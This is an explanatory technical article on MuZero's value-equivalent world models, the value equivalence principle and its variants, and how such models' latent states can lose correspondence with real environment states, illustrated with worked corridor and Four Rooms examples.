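# Value-equivalent world models and their loss of grounding in real states

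## How MuZero plans without predicting observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act from rewards. Some of these programs also learn a world model, a function that predicts what follows from an action, and use it to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions before acting. World models have typically predicted what the program would observe next, such as the next frame of a video game. The model in MuZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2019, instead predicts the coming rewards, the value of the resulting situation (how good it is), and which actions look promising there. It never predicts a frame or a board. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, roughly because it only has to match the environment's values.

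MuZero matched or beat the best programs of its time at Go, chess, shogi and most Atari games. But its predictions about the future pass through long vectors of numbers whose meaning nobody fixed in advance, so there is no image of the board or screen to show what it predicts three moves ahead.

### States, values and the Bellman operator

A toy example can introduce the basic vocabulary. A robot stands in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock in C. A lamp on the wall switches on and off at random and affects nothing else.

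The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's cell and whether the lamp is on. An *action* is a move the robot can make, left or right (moving left from A leaves it in A). After each action the environment returns a numerical *reward*, which is 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. Entering C also ends the episode. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The robot's program usually receives an *observation*, such as a camera image showing the cell and the lamp, instead of direct access to the state.

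The *value function* of a policy, in the standard definition that He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state when the program follows that policy from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Under the policy "always go right", B has value 1 and A has value 0.9, because the reward arrives one step later from A. Under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step, B's value drops to about 0.79 and A's to about 0.65. The lamp doesn't affect any of these values.

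The *Bellman operator* of a policy takes any guess $v$ at the values and updates it by looking one step ahead. It replaces the value of each state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If we start with a guess of 0 everywhere and repeatedly apply the operator for "always go right", the first application sets B to 1 and leaves A at 0, the second sets A to 0.9, and the third changes nothing. In general, a policy's value function is the only function that its Bellman operator leaves unchanged.

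The robot could do this calculation without moving, as long as something supplied the reward $r$ and the transition probabilities $p$. The rules of Go supply both, but nobody has a table of $p$ for a camera or an Atari screen, so the program has to learn a substitute.

### Three learned functions

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built that substitute from three neural networks. They wrote $s$ for the network's internal state, but here $s$ still means the real state, and $z$ means the internal state, also called the *latent state* or hidden state.

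- The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a first latent state: $z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: $(\hat r^k, z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value: $(p^k,v^k)=f(z^k)$. He and colleagues call this policy the *policy prior*, since it is a first guess at good actions that the search then refines.

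For an Atari game, $h$ receives the last 32 frames at 96 by 96 pixels and the last 32 actions, more than a million numbers in total. It condenses them into 9,216 numbers, arranged as a 6 by 6 grid with 256 at each position. After that, $g$ can run repeatedly on its own output with no further observations, which is called *unrolling* the model.

In the original system, $g$ is deterministic, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 extension that handles chance by adding a learned node between the program's action and the next state.

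### One move of tree search

MuZero chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that have looked best so far. The root of the tree holds $z^0$, every other node holds a latent state that $g$ produced, and each edge represents an action. For each edge, the search stores a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$, a prior probability $P$ from $f$, and the reward and next latent state that $g$ predicted. The search runs a fixed number of simulations per move, 800 in the board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation has three stages.

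The first stage is selection. The simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest score:

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(z,a)+P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\,c\right]$$

The factor $c$ equals $1.25+\log\big((\sum_b N(z,b)+19653)/19652\big)$, which stays close to 1.25 in a search of ordinary size. The second term of the score is large for an action with a high prior probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the search visits that action more.

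Suppose the robot is in A and three simulations have already run, one going left and two going right. The averages are 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, and the priors are 0.3 and 0.7. Left scores 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82 and right scores 0.6 + 0.51 = 1.11, so the next simulation goes right. Suppose the rule also selects right at the next node, where no simulation has tried that action yet.

That triggers expansion, which adds one node to the tree. The search calls $g$ once, on the latent state it has reached and the new action, and gets a reward and a new latent state. It then calls $f$ once on the new latent state and gets a value and a set of priors. A well-trained model might return a reward of 0.98 and a value of 0.02 when the true reward is 1 and the true value is 0.

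The last stage is backup. For a path of $l$ steps from the root, the search forms the estimate

$$\hat r^1+\gamma \hat r^2+\dots+\gamma^{l-1}\hat r^l+\gamma^l v^l$$

and does the same from each later node on the path. In the corridor the second step right earns 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 1.00, and the first earns 0 + 0.9 × 1.00 ≈ 0.90. The search averages each figure into the $Q$ of its edge and adds one to the count, so right at the root moves from 0.6 over two visits to 0.70 over three. (In games with unbounded scores MuZero first rescales $Q$ to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far. The example skips this.)

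After the last simulation, the program picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, where $N(a)$ is the action's visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature. With 12 visits to left, 38 to right and $T=1$, the robot goes right 76 percent of the time. In the Atari runs, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ to 0.25 by the end of training. At that temperature, the robot would go right 99 percent of the time with the same counts.

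The camera image enters this procedure once, at the root. Everything below the root comes from $g$ and $f$.

### The training loss

MuZero trains on its own play. It stores finished games or stretches of play, picks a moment $t$ from them, computes $z^0$ from the observations up to that moment, and unrolls $g$ for $K$ steps with the actions that the program really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$ throughout. The loss compares the model's predictions at each step with what actually followed:

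$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r_t^{k})+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},v_t^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^{k})\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights of all three networks, which are trained together, and the final term keeps those weights small. Since $h$ predicts no reward, the reward term applies only from $k=1$, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) starts the reward sum there.

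The three targets come from different places. The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is simply the reward that the environment paid out. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits that each action received at the root when the program searched at time $t+k$, with the real observation in front of it. The value target is an n-step return:

$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

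Each reward is indexed by the time at which it arrives. The last term, $\nu_{t+n}$, is the search's estimate of the value $n$ steps later. Using an estimate as part of a target is called *bootstrapping*. In Atari, $n$ was 10. In board games, the target is the final result (−1, 0 or +1), and the reward term drops out because there are no rewards before the end. The system improves through the policy term, because search usually finds better moves than the prior alone, and training $f$ to imitate the search gives the next search a better prior.

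Each term in this loss compares a predicted reward, value or set of action probabilities with its target. No term compares a latent state with an observation, or compares $z^k$, the latent state after $k$ unrolled steps, with $h(o_1,\dots,o_{t+k})$, the latent state that MuZero computes from the real observations up to that step. The two vectors can therefore be far apart without increasing the loss, as long as both give the correct predictions. According to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a defining feature of MuZero-style algorithms is that they learn the latent dynamics only implicitly, by predicting costs, values and actions at later steps. Other researchers have since added the missing comparisons to the original algorithm, using decoders that turn latent states back into observations and consistency losses that pull $z^k$ towards the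 encoding of what actually followed.

### AlphaZero and Dreamer

MuZero's search comes almost unchanged from its predecessor, AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of each game. After training, it lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns move probabilities and an expected result, much as $f$ does. Unlike MuZero, AlphaZero uses a simulator that applies the true rules to each move it considers and produces the next position, so every node in its search tree is a real position that a person could set up on a board and check.

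AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to compute transitions, exclude illegal moves and recognize finished games. MuZero computes transitions with a learned dynamics function instead. It consults the environment to exclude illegal moves only at the root, and deeper in the tree it excludes none. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in the games it trains on. The search also does not treat finished games specially. Training treats the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves, so the search can continue past a checkmate, and the network should then keep predicting the same value. A MuZero tree can therefore contain nodes that correspond to no position any game could reach. These nodes do not harm the choice of move as long as their predicted values and priors do not mislead the search.

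Dreamer agents also plan or learn in latent space, but their model is trained to reconstruct observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an encoder compresses each input into a latent representation, a dynamics predictor forecasts the next representation, and a decoder reconstructs the input. The loss penalizes reconstruction errors and mismatches between the predicted and encoded representations, neither of which appears in MuZero's loss. Because the decoder can turn predicted representations into images, people can see what the model predicts. Given 5 frames of a maze and the actions that follow, it generates the next 45 frames. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer learns a policy from imagined sequences during training and then acts from that policy without search.

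World models still commonly learn by reconstructing observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists a decoder as one of the four components of a generic world model, and Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learns its latent codes by compressing and restoring video frames. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) is slightly closer to MuZero because it removes the decoder, but it still trains the latent state to align with an embedding of the current observation, which MuZero's loss does not do.

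### What MuZero achieved in 2019

Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go, where it also used less computation per node. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Go model with searches of about a tenth of a second. When they tested it with searches of up to ten seconds, MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator.

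On 57 Atari games, scored so that random play is 0 percent and a human tester's play is 100 percent, MuZero reached a median of 2,041 percent. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which learns without a model, reached 1,921 percent, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A variant of MuZero that re-runs its search on old games to update its training targets reached 731 percent with a hundredth of the data, compared with the previous best of 431 percent for that amount of data. MuZero scored zero on some games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare.

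In Atari, extra search helped MuZero far less than in Go and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. MuZero played well even when it followed the policy prior with hardly any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari. They also think that by the end of training the prior has learned most of what search can add.

DeepMind (2022) adapted MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video. Fortune (2022) reported that the system was running on most YouTube videos, its first full-scale business application.

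Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it" and serves only to predict policies, values and rewards. It need not match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. They present this as an advantage because the model has to represent far less, and say the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

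### Current systems

Researchers still use the design, mostly in games and simulated robotics. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained ScaleZero, a single model with tree search that handles 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks and 4 text adventures about as well as separate specialised agents. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) presents ObjectZero, which extends EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero that learns from less data. ObjectZero's latent state is a set of vectors, one per object, which come from a pretrained, frozen image encoder.

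For robots with continuous movements, the TD-MPC family keeps the value-equivalent model but replaces the tree with a planner that optimises a whole sequence of actions at once. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) explicitly places this family in the MuZero line. Its version set a new record for learning from little data on two standard sets of simulated control tasks, where it needed 57 percent fewer steps than its predecessor to reach the same performance. Another member of the family runs the full planner only on some steps, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) tests it on 103 control tasks.

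None of these systems follows the 2019 recipe exactly. ScaleZero, EfficientZero V2 and the TD-MPC family all train the predicted next latent state to resemble the encoded one, so their latent states are shaped by more than reward, value and policy. However, the TD-MPC systems still train their value and reward networks on unrolled latent states, as MuZero does. Evers and colleagues point out that when the dynamics model makes a large error, this training teaches those networks to compensate for it. The predicted value can then be right even though the latent state used to compute it is wrong.

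### Grounding

A world model is *grounded* to the extent that its latent states correspond dependably to real states, so that facts about the real state can be read from the latent one. To be dependable, the correspondence has to hold after unrolling and in situations that training did not cover, as well as on familiar data. A model can be grounded for some variables and not for others. In the corridor, a MuZero-style model has to distinguish A from B because their values differ, but it doesn't have to track the lamp. It may drop the lamp, get it wrong after two unrolled steps, or happen to carry it along correctly because it was in the image. The reward, value and policy terms of the loss can be equally low in all three cases.

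## Which models count as value equivalent

A general standard for which models are good enough for planning cannot require them to predict the right next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed such a standard in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that two models should count as different only if they give different results in the calculations the planner will use them for.

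### Equal Bellman updates

In their definition, a model is a reward function $\tilde r$ together with transition probabilities $\tilde p$, over the same states and actions as the environment. Putting $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ into the Bellman operator in place of $r$ and $p$ gives the model's own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi$. Now choose a set Π of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to every state. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment with respect to Π and $\mathcal{V}$ if

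$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi v=\mathcal{T}^\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

So a model is never value equivalent outright, only with respect to a choice of policies and functions.

Suppose the lamp in the corridor example is on half the time, independently at each step. Let Π contain only "always go right" and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only that policy's value function, which is 0.9 in A and 1 in B whether the lamp is on or off. A model that has the movements and rewards right, but in which the lamp is always on from the next step onwards, is value equivalent because its update matches the environment's in both A and B. In A, for example, both updates give 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the model is no longer value equivalent, because in A the environment's update of this function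 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the model's is 0.9.

The definition compares model and environment state by state, so the two must share a set of states. MuZero doesn't strictly fit this definition, because it learns its latent states along with its dynamics. Grimm and colleagues assume that the states are given and leave open whether training for value equivalence also produces a suitable representation. *VPFlow* (2026), a method that learns to reach goals from recorded data, applies the idea directly to latent states. It treats two latent states as equivalent for a goal if the value function assigns them the same value. A predicted latent state then only has to lie on the right level set, which is the set of states with the right value.

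### How the class shrinks

Each policy or function added to the sets imposes further conditions, so the class of value-equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model meets every condition, so it stays in the class, provided it is among the models under consideration. If Π contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, no other model is value equivalent.

Under a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, applying the Bellman operator to the function that is 0 everywhere gives the expected reward $r(s,a)$ at $s$. Applying it to a function that is 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere gives $r(s,a)+\gamma p(s'\mid s,a)$. A model that agrees with the environment on both has the right reward and the right probability of reaching $s'$. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition table.

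This takes far fewer than all policies and functions. Suppose the model's rewards are already correct. Expectations are linear, so a model that agrees with the environment on two functions also agrees on any weighted sum of them. A new function therefore narrows the class only if it isn't a weighted sum of the old ones. One policy per action is enough. In the corridor, "always go left" and "always go right" cover every policy, since any policy mixes the two actions in some proportion in each state.

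For a finite environment with known rewards, Grimm and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much freedom is left. Let $m$ be the number of policies in Π, none of them a state-by-state combination of the others, and let $k$ be the number of linearly independent functions in $\mathcal{V}$. The dimension of the class of value-equivalent transition tables, which is the number of independent ways in which its members can vary, is at most

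$$|S|\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take 10 states and 4 actions. The transition table has 40 rows, one for each pair of state and action, and each row lists 10 probabilities that sum to 1. Nine of them can vary freely, so an unconstrained table has 40 × 9 = 360 free dimensions. With four policies ($m=4$, one for each action) and three functions ($k=3$), the bound is 10 × (40 − 12) = 280. At most 280 of the 360 dimensions remain.

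The bound is loose because its proof ignores that each row sums to 1. Three functions give three equations per row, and the row sum gives a fourth unless some weighted sum of the functions is constant. With the fourth equation, at most 40 × 6 = 240 dimensions remain. With or without it, agreement on three functions leaves most of the table undetermined. The bound reaches zero only at $k=10$, when there are as many functions as states, which is infeasible for Go or Atari.

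### Many goals instead of one

One way to enlarge $\mathcal{V}$ is to train on more than one reward function, since each has its own value function. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked how many reward functions are needed for the values to determine the dynamics. In a maze with a single goal and no randomness, the best achievable value of a square is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. Two squares equally far from the goal therefore have the same value, so the values don't determine which of them an action leads to.

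They prove that in a finite environment without randomness, a single reward function is enough if no two states have the same reward plus discounted value. The maze's goal fails this test. With randomness, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, but fewer were enough in their experiments. In Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind disturbed it and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

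In Reacher, a simulated arm, four goals defined only by position were enough to recover a model that was also accurate about velocity. That is encouraging for grounding, but velocity affects where the arm goes next and therefore the values. No number of position goals would reveal the lamp, which affects neither. The recovery method also returns a complete model even when there are too few goals. In the tabular version, anything the values don't determine stays as it was in the initial guess.

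### Why accept a wrong model

Limited capacity is the reason to want fewer functions, even though more would bring the model closer to the truth. A network that cannot represent the whole environment has to get something wrong, and Grimm and colleagues argue that its errors should be confined to what planning doesn't use.

They illustrate this with a three-state example. Every move into state 1 gives a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the best plan is to stay in state 1 as often as possible. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. For each action, the model can adjust only the probability of moving to state 2, and it splits the rest equally between states 1 and 3. The table compares the truth with two ways of fitting this model. Maximum likelihood makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, while the value-equivalent fit matches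 the Bellman updates of a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere as closely as possible.

| From state 1 | $a$: to 1, 2, 3 | $b$: to 1, 2, 3 | Action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ |
| Value-equivalent fit | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |

The value-equivalent fit leads to the right action but gets the transitions wrong, which is a deliberate trade under the principle. It predicts that $a$ leads to state 3 half the time, though it never does, and that $a$ never leads to state 2, though it does 40 percent of the time.

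Grimm and colleagues found similar results in larger tests, using Four Rooms and Catch, a game of moving a paddle under a falling ball. They restricted the rank of the transition tables, which limits how complex the tables can be. Plans from value-equivalent models earned more reward than plans from maximum-likelihood models in all the settings they show, and the gap was widest where the models were most restricted.

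### Order-k and proper value equivalence

The original definition requires agreement after a single Bellman update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed this. A model is *order-k* value equivalent if it agrees with the environment after $k$ updates in a row:

$$(\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi)^k v=(\mathcal{T}^\pi)^k v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

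The original definition is the case $k=1$. Larger $k$ lets in models that are wrong along the way, as a simplified version of a construction from their proofs shows. An environment has two states and one action. Leaving state 1 pays 1 and leads to state 2, and leaving state 2 pays nothing and leads back to state 1. In the model, by contrast, nothing ever moves. State 1 leads to itself and pays about 0.526 at every step, and state 2 leads to itself and pays about 0.474. With a discount of 0.9, two steps from state 1 are worth 1 in the environment and 0.526 × 1.9 ≈ 1 in the model. Two steps from state 2 are worth 0.9 in both. After two steps, both the environment and the model are back where they started, so their two-step updates agree for every function whatsoever. Their one-step updates do not. (MuZero would penalise this particular model, because its loss also compares the reward at each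 step.)

If two-step updates agree for all functions, so do four-step and six-step updates, since these just repeat the same calculation. In general, as long as updating a function in $\mathcal{V}$ gives another function in $\mathcal{V}$, the order-k class lies inside the order-K class whenever $k$ divides $K$. As the number of updates goes to infinity, every starting function converges to the policy's value function, so it no longer matters which functions we chose. What remains is *proper value equivalence*:

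$$\tilde v^\pi=v^\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

Here $\tilde v^\pi$ is the value function of policy π in the model. A proper value-equivalent model gives every policy in Π the right value in every state.

Equivalently, a model is proper value equivalent exactly when its operator for each policy leaves that policy's value function unchanged, so that $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi v^\pi=v^\pi$. This class is larger because each policy has to satisfy the condition only for its own value function. With ten policies, the proper class imposes ten conditions, while the order-one class with the same ten value functions imposes a hundred, one for each pairing of a policy with a function.

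### An ending that never happens

A state might lead with equal probability to two endings, with rewards of 0 and 10. With a discount of 0.9, its value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5. The environment might also have an ending with a reward of 5 that the agent can reach from elsewhere but never from this state. A model in which this state always leads to that ending gives the state the same value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The model's values are all correct, even though it predicts with certainty an outcome that never follows from this state.

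The model stays in the proper class even when Π contains every policy, because the agent has no choices to make once it reaches an ending, so each ending has the same value under every policy. A function that is 1 at the ending that gives a reward of 10 and 0 everywhere else would rule the model out, because the function's update is 0.45 in the environment and 0 in the model. But no policy has that function as its value function, so proper value equivalence doesn't require the model to match its update. The proper class can therefore contain several models even when every policy is included, whereas the order-one class with all functions contains only the true model.

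The example depends on the endings offering no choice. Suppose the ending that pays 10 were replaced with a room containing two buttons, one that pays 10 and one that pays nothing. Under a policy that presses the second button, the state's true value would drop to 0, while the model would still give 4.5. When a policy changes the value of only one possible next state, the resulting change in the current state's value shows how often the model goes there. Grimm and colleagues write that the proper class generally contains more than one model, but its size depends on where the environment offers choices that affect value.

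### Superfluous variables

The lamp is an example of a more general result, Proposition 3 in the 2021 paper. Suppose that a state splits into two parts, $s=(x,y)$, where $y$ can take more than one value. If

$$v^\pi(x,y)=v^\pi(x)\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

then the class of order-one models for Π and all functions is strictly smaller than the proper class for Π. In other words, proper value equivalence tolerates models that full agreement on one-step updates would exclude.

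The proof constructs one of these models for each possible value $y_0$ of $y$. The model keeps the environment's rewards and its transitions for $x$, but its next $y$ is always $y_0$. The values of the policies in Π all stay correct because they depend only on the next $x$. In the corridor, one model has the lamp stuck on and the other has it stuck off. At most one of them can match the environment's lamp, so at least one is in the proper class but not in the order-one class.

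Grimm and colleagues compare $y$ to the background of an image, or any other sensory data irrelevant to the agent's goal, and note that a model can give it arbitrary dynamics without affecting planning. People might still care about $y$, for example if it represents a warning light that no reward depends on.

The values of the policies in Π must not depend on $y$. They can depend on it even when $y$ has no effect on the rewards or on $x$, because a policy can react to $y$. For example, a policy might go right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. The lamp still has no effect on the corridor, but under this policy the value of B is 1 with the lamp on and about 0.58 with it off. In the model with the lamp stuck on, the value of A with the lamp on is 0.9, while the true value is about 0.71. This model is therefore not proper value equivalent for any Π that contains the policy.

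So the proposition applies to the lamp only if Π excludes policies whose actions depend on the lamp. Grimm and colleagues prove that proper value-equivalent models are sufficient for optimal planning when Π is the set of all deterministic policies, but that set includes many policies that depend on the lamp. An agent that sees the lamp in its camera image could follow one, although a well-trained agent has no reason to. Whether a variable is superfluous therefore depends partly on the agent's policies, and can change as they change during training.

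### Diagonal moves in Four Rooms

To see what such models look like, Grimm and colleagues trained some in a version of Four Rooms with 104 squares. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes the intended way 80 percent of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction. Walls stop it, and entering the top right square gives a reward of 1.

For each of several orders $k$, from 1 up to the proper class, Grimm and colleagues started 120 models from random tables and updated each one 500,000 times. Models of higher order ended up more spread out, as the theory predicts. They then picked one proper value-equivalent model at random and compared 5,000 runs of 30 steps in it with runs in the real environment, using the real environment's optimal policy in both. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the environment never allows. Grimm and colleagues comment that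 these differences must "balance out", since the model has the same values as the environment under any policy.

That last claim is slightly too strong for a trained model. Training used 100,000 randomly generated policies and reduced the error in their values without necessarily removing it. In Four Rooms, exact agreement on all policies would rule out the diagonal moves, for the same reason as with the two buttons. The choice of action matters in every square, and changing it in one square shifts the value function in a direction independent of the others. These changes therefore give as many independent equations as a row of the model has unknowns, and only the true row satisfies them all.

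The diagonal moves must therefore remain in the model because the values agree only approximately. Random policies rarely head for the goal, so their value functions are probably similar and constrain the transitions only weakly. If anything, this makes the experiment more relevant to systems like MuZero, because a trained network never matches the values exactly either. The experiment suggests that a model can have very small value errors and still contain impossible transitions.

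### Where the idea came from

The complaint behind value equivalence is older than MuZero. A model that predicts observations well on average may be poor at the few predictions on which a decision depends. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues, among them André Barreto, who later co-wrote both value-equivalence papers, turned this into a training loss called value-aware model learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the 2017 version as

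$$\sup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\big\lVert \tilde P v-Pv\big\rVert_\mu$$

Here $Pv$ is the expected value of $v$ at the next state, $\tilde Pv$ is the same expectation under the model, and μ is the distribution of the data. The loss penalises the largest difference between the two expectations over all functions in $\mathcal{V}$. It uses the worst case because the true value function isn't known in advance. In 2018 Farahmand replaced this with an iterative version that takes less computation. The model only has to match the environment's expectation for the current estimate of the value function, and the model and the estimate are improved in turns.

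A rich enough $\mathcal{V}$ makes this loss almost as demanding as ordinary prediction. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2018 that if $\mathcal{V}$ contains all sufficiently smooth functions, the loss becomes a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the same reason, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as $\mathcal{V}$ grows. Grimm and colleagues call the two theories complementary, since Farahmand's analyses how to minimise the loss and theirs describes which models bring it to zero.

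Meanwhile, other researchers built networks that used the idea without this theory. The Predictron, published by David Silver and colleagues in 2017, unrolled a learned model over abstract states and was trained only to predict values. It had no actions, so it could evaluate a process but not choose what to do in it. Value Prediction Networks, published the same year by Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee, added actions and learned to predict rewards and values along sequences of actions. MuZero uses much the same kind of model and adds a tree search and a policy prediction.

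In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues place these systems in their framework, though they acknowledge leaving out many details. The Predictron uses no policies but many functions, because it predicts values for a range of artificial rewards. Value Prediction Networks use many action sequences but only one value function. MuZero uses many action sequences and many functions, because it predicts the components of its policy as well as a distribution over possible values. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this may explain why MuZero performs better. This is plausible, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

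### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is another way to decide what a model can ignore, but it groups states instead of comparing models. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Bisimulation metrics measure how far two states are from meeting this condition, and researchers now use them to train the encoders of deep networks.

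In the corridor, "A with the lamp on" and "A with the lamp off" belong to the same group because each action has the same consequences in both. This holds even if a policy's actions depend on the lamp, because the definition refers to actions, not policies.

The example with the endings gives a different result. One state leads to a reward of 0 or 10, and a second state always leads to 5. Both have the value 4.5, so a criterion based only on values can merge them. Bisimulation keeps them apart because the three endings give different rewards and so belong to different groups. An encoder that respected bisimulation would retain the difference between a random reward and a certain one, which a value function loses by averaging.

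Grimm and colleagues stress in the 2021 paper that bisimulation concerns how to represent states, while proper value equivalence concerns which model to learn once a representation exists. One can combine the two by adding to $\mathcal{V}$, for each group, a function that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. A model that has the right rewards and agrees with the environment on the one-step updates of all these functions also has the right probabilities of moving between groups. This would exclude the model that always predicts the ending with a reward of 5.

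Recent work on world models often cites the two ideas together. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes bisimulation as organising states by behaviour instead of appearance, and its method adds training examples that separate situations that look alike or whose values differ. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a latent state built for forecasting and one built for choosing actions need different tests because they retain different information. Bisimulation retains more information than values do, but it preserves only differences that eventually affect some reward. The lamp never affects any reward, so an encoder trained this way can drop it too.

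## What the principle guarantees about the resulting plan

A model that gets values right is useful only if planning in it leads to good actions. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model meets the demanding condition of being proper value equivalent for every deterministic policy, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

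The proof is by contradiction. Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the environment and $\tilde\pi$ one that is optimal in the model. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ is not optimal in the environment. Then $\pi^*$ has a higher value than $\tilde\pi$ at some state $s$. The model gives both policies their true values, so $\pi^*$ also has the higher value at $s$ in the model, which contradicts the optimality of $\tilde\pi$ there.

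The argument uses only values, so a model full of impossible transitions satisfies the theorem as well as the true model does, as long as the values are exact. "Optimal" refers to expected discounted reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the plan limits rare bad outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the planner finds the model's optimal policy, which MuZero's limited search may not do.

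### One missing policy

Leaving one policy out of the set can break the guarantee. If we ignore the lamp, the robot in the corridor has four deterministic policies, because it can go left or right in each of A and B. A model might be correct except for a one-way barrier that keeps the robot in A when it tries to move right.

| Action in A, action in B | True values of A and B | Model's values of A and B |
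| --- | --- | --- |
| right, right | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| left, right | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| right, left | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| left, left | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The model gives the correct value for every policy except "always go right". In the model, A is worth 0 whatever the robot does, so "left in A, right in B" counts as optimal. In the real corridor, a robot that starts in A and follows this policy never reaches the dock. The same thing can happen in any environment where the missing policy is the only optimal one. For this reason, Grimm and colleagues argue that without further information about the environment or the agent, no larger proper class guarantees optimal planning.

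In practice, training can use only a sample of the deterministic policies because there are so many. Four Rooms, with 104 squares and four actions, has $4^{104}$ of them, or about $4\times10^{62}$.

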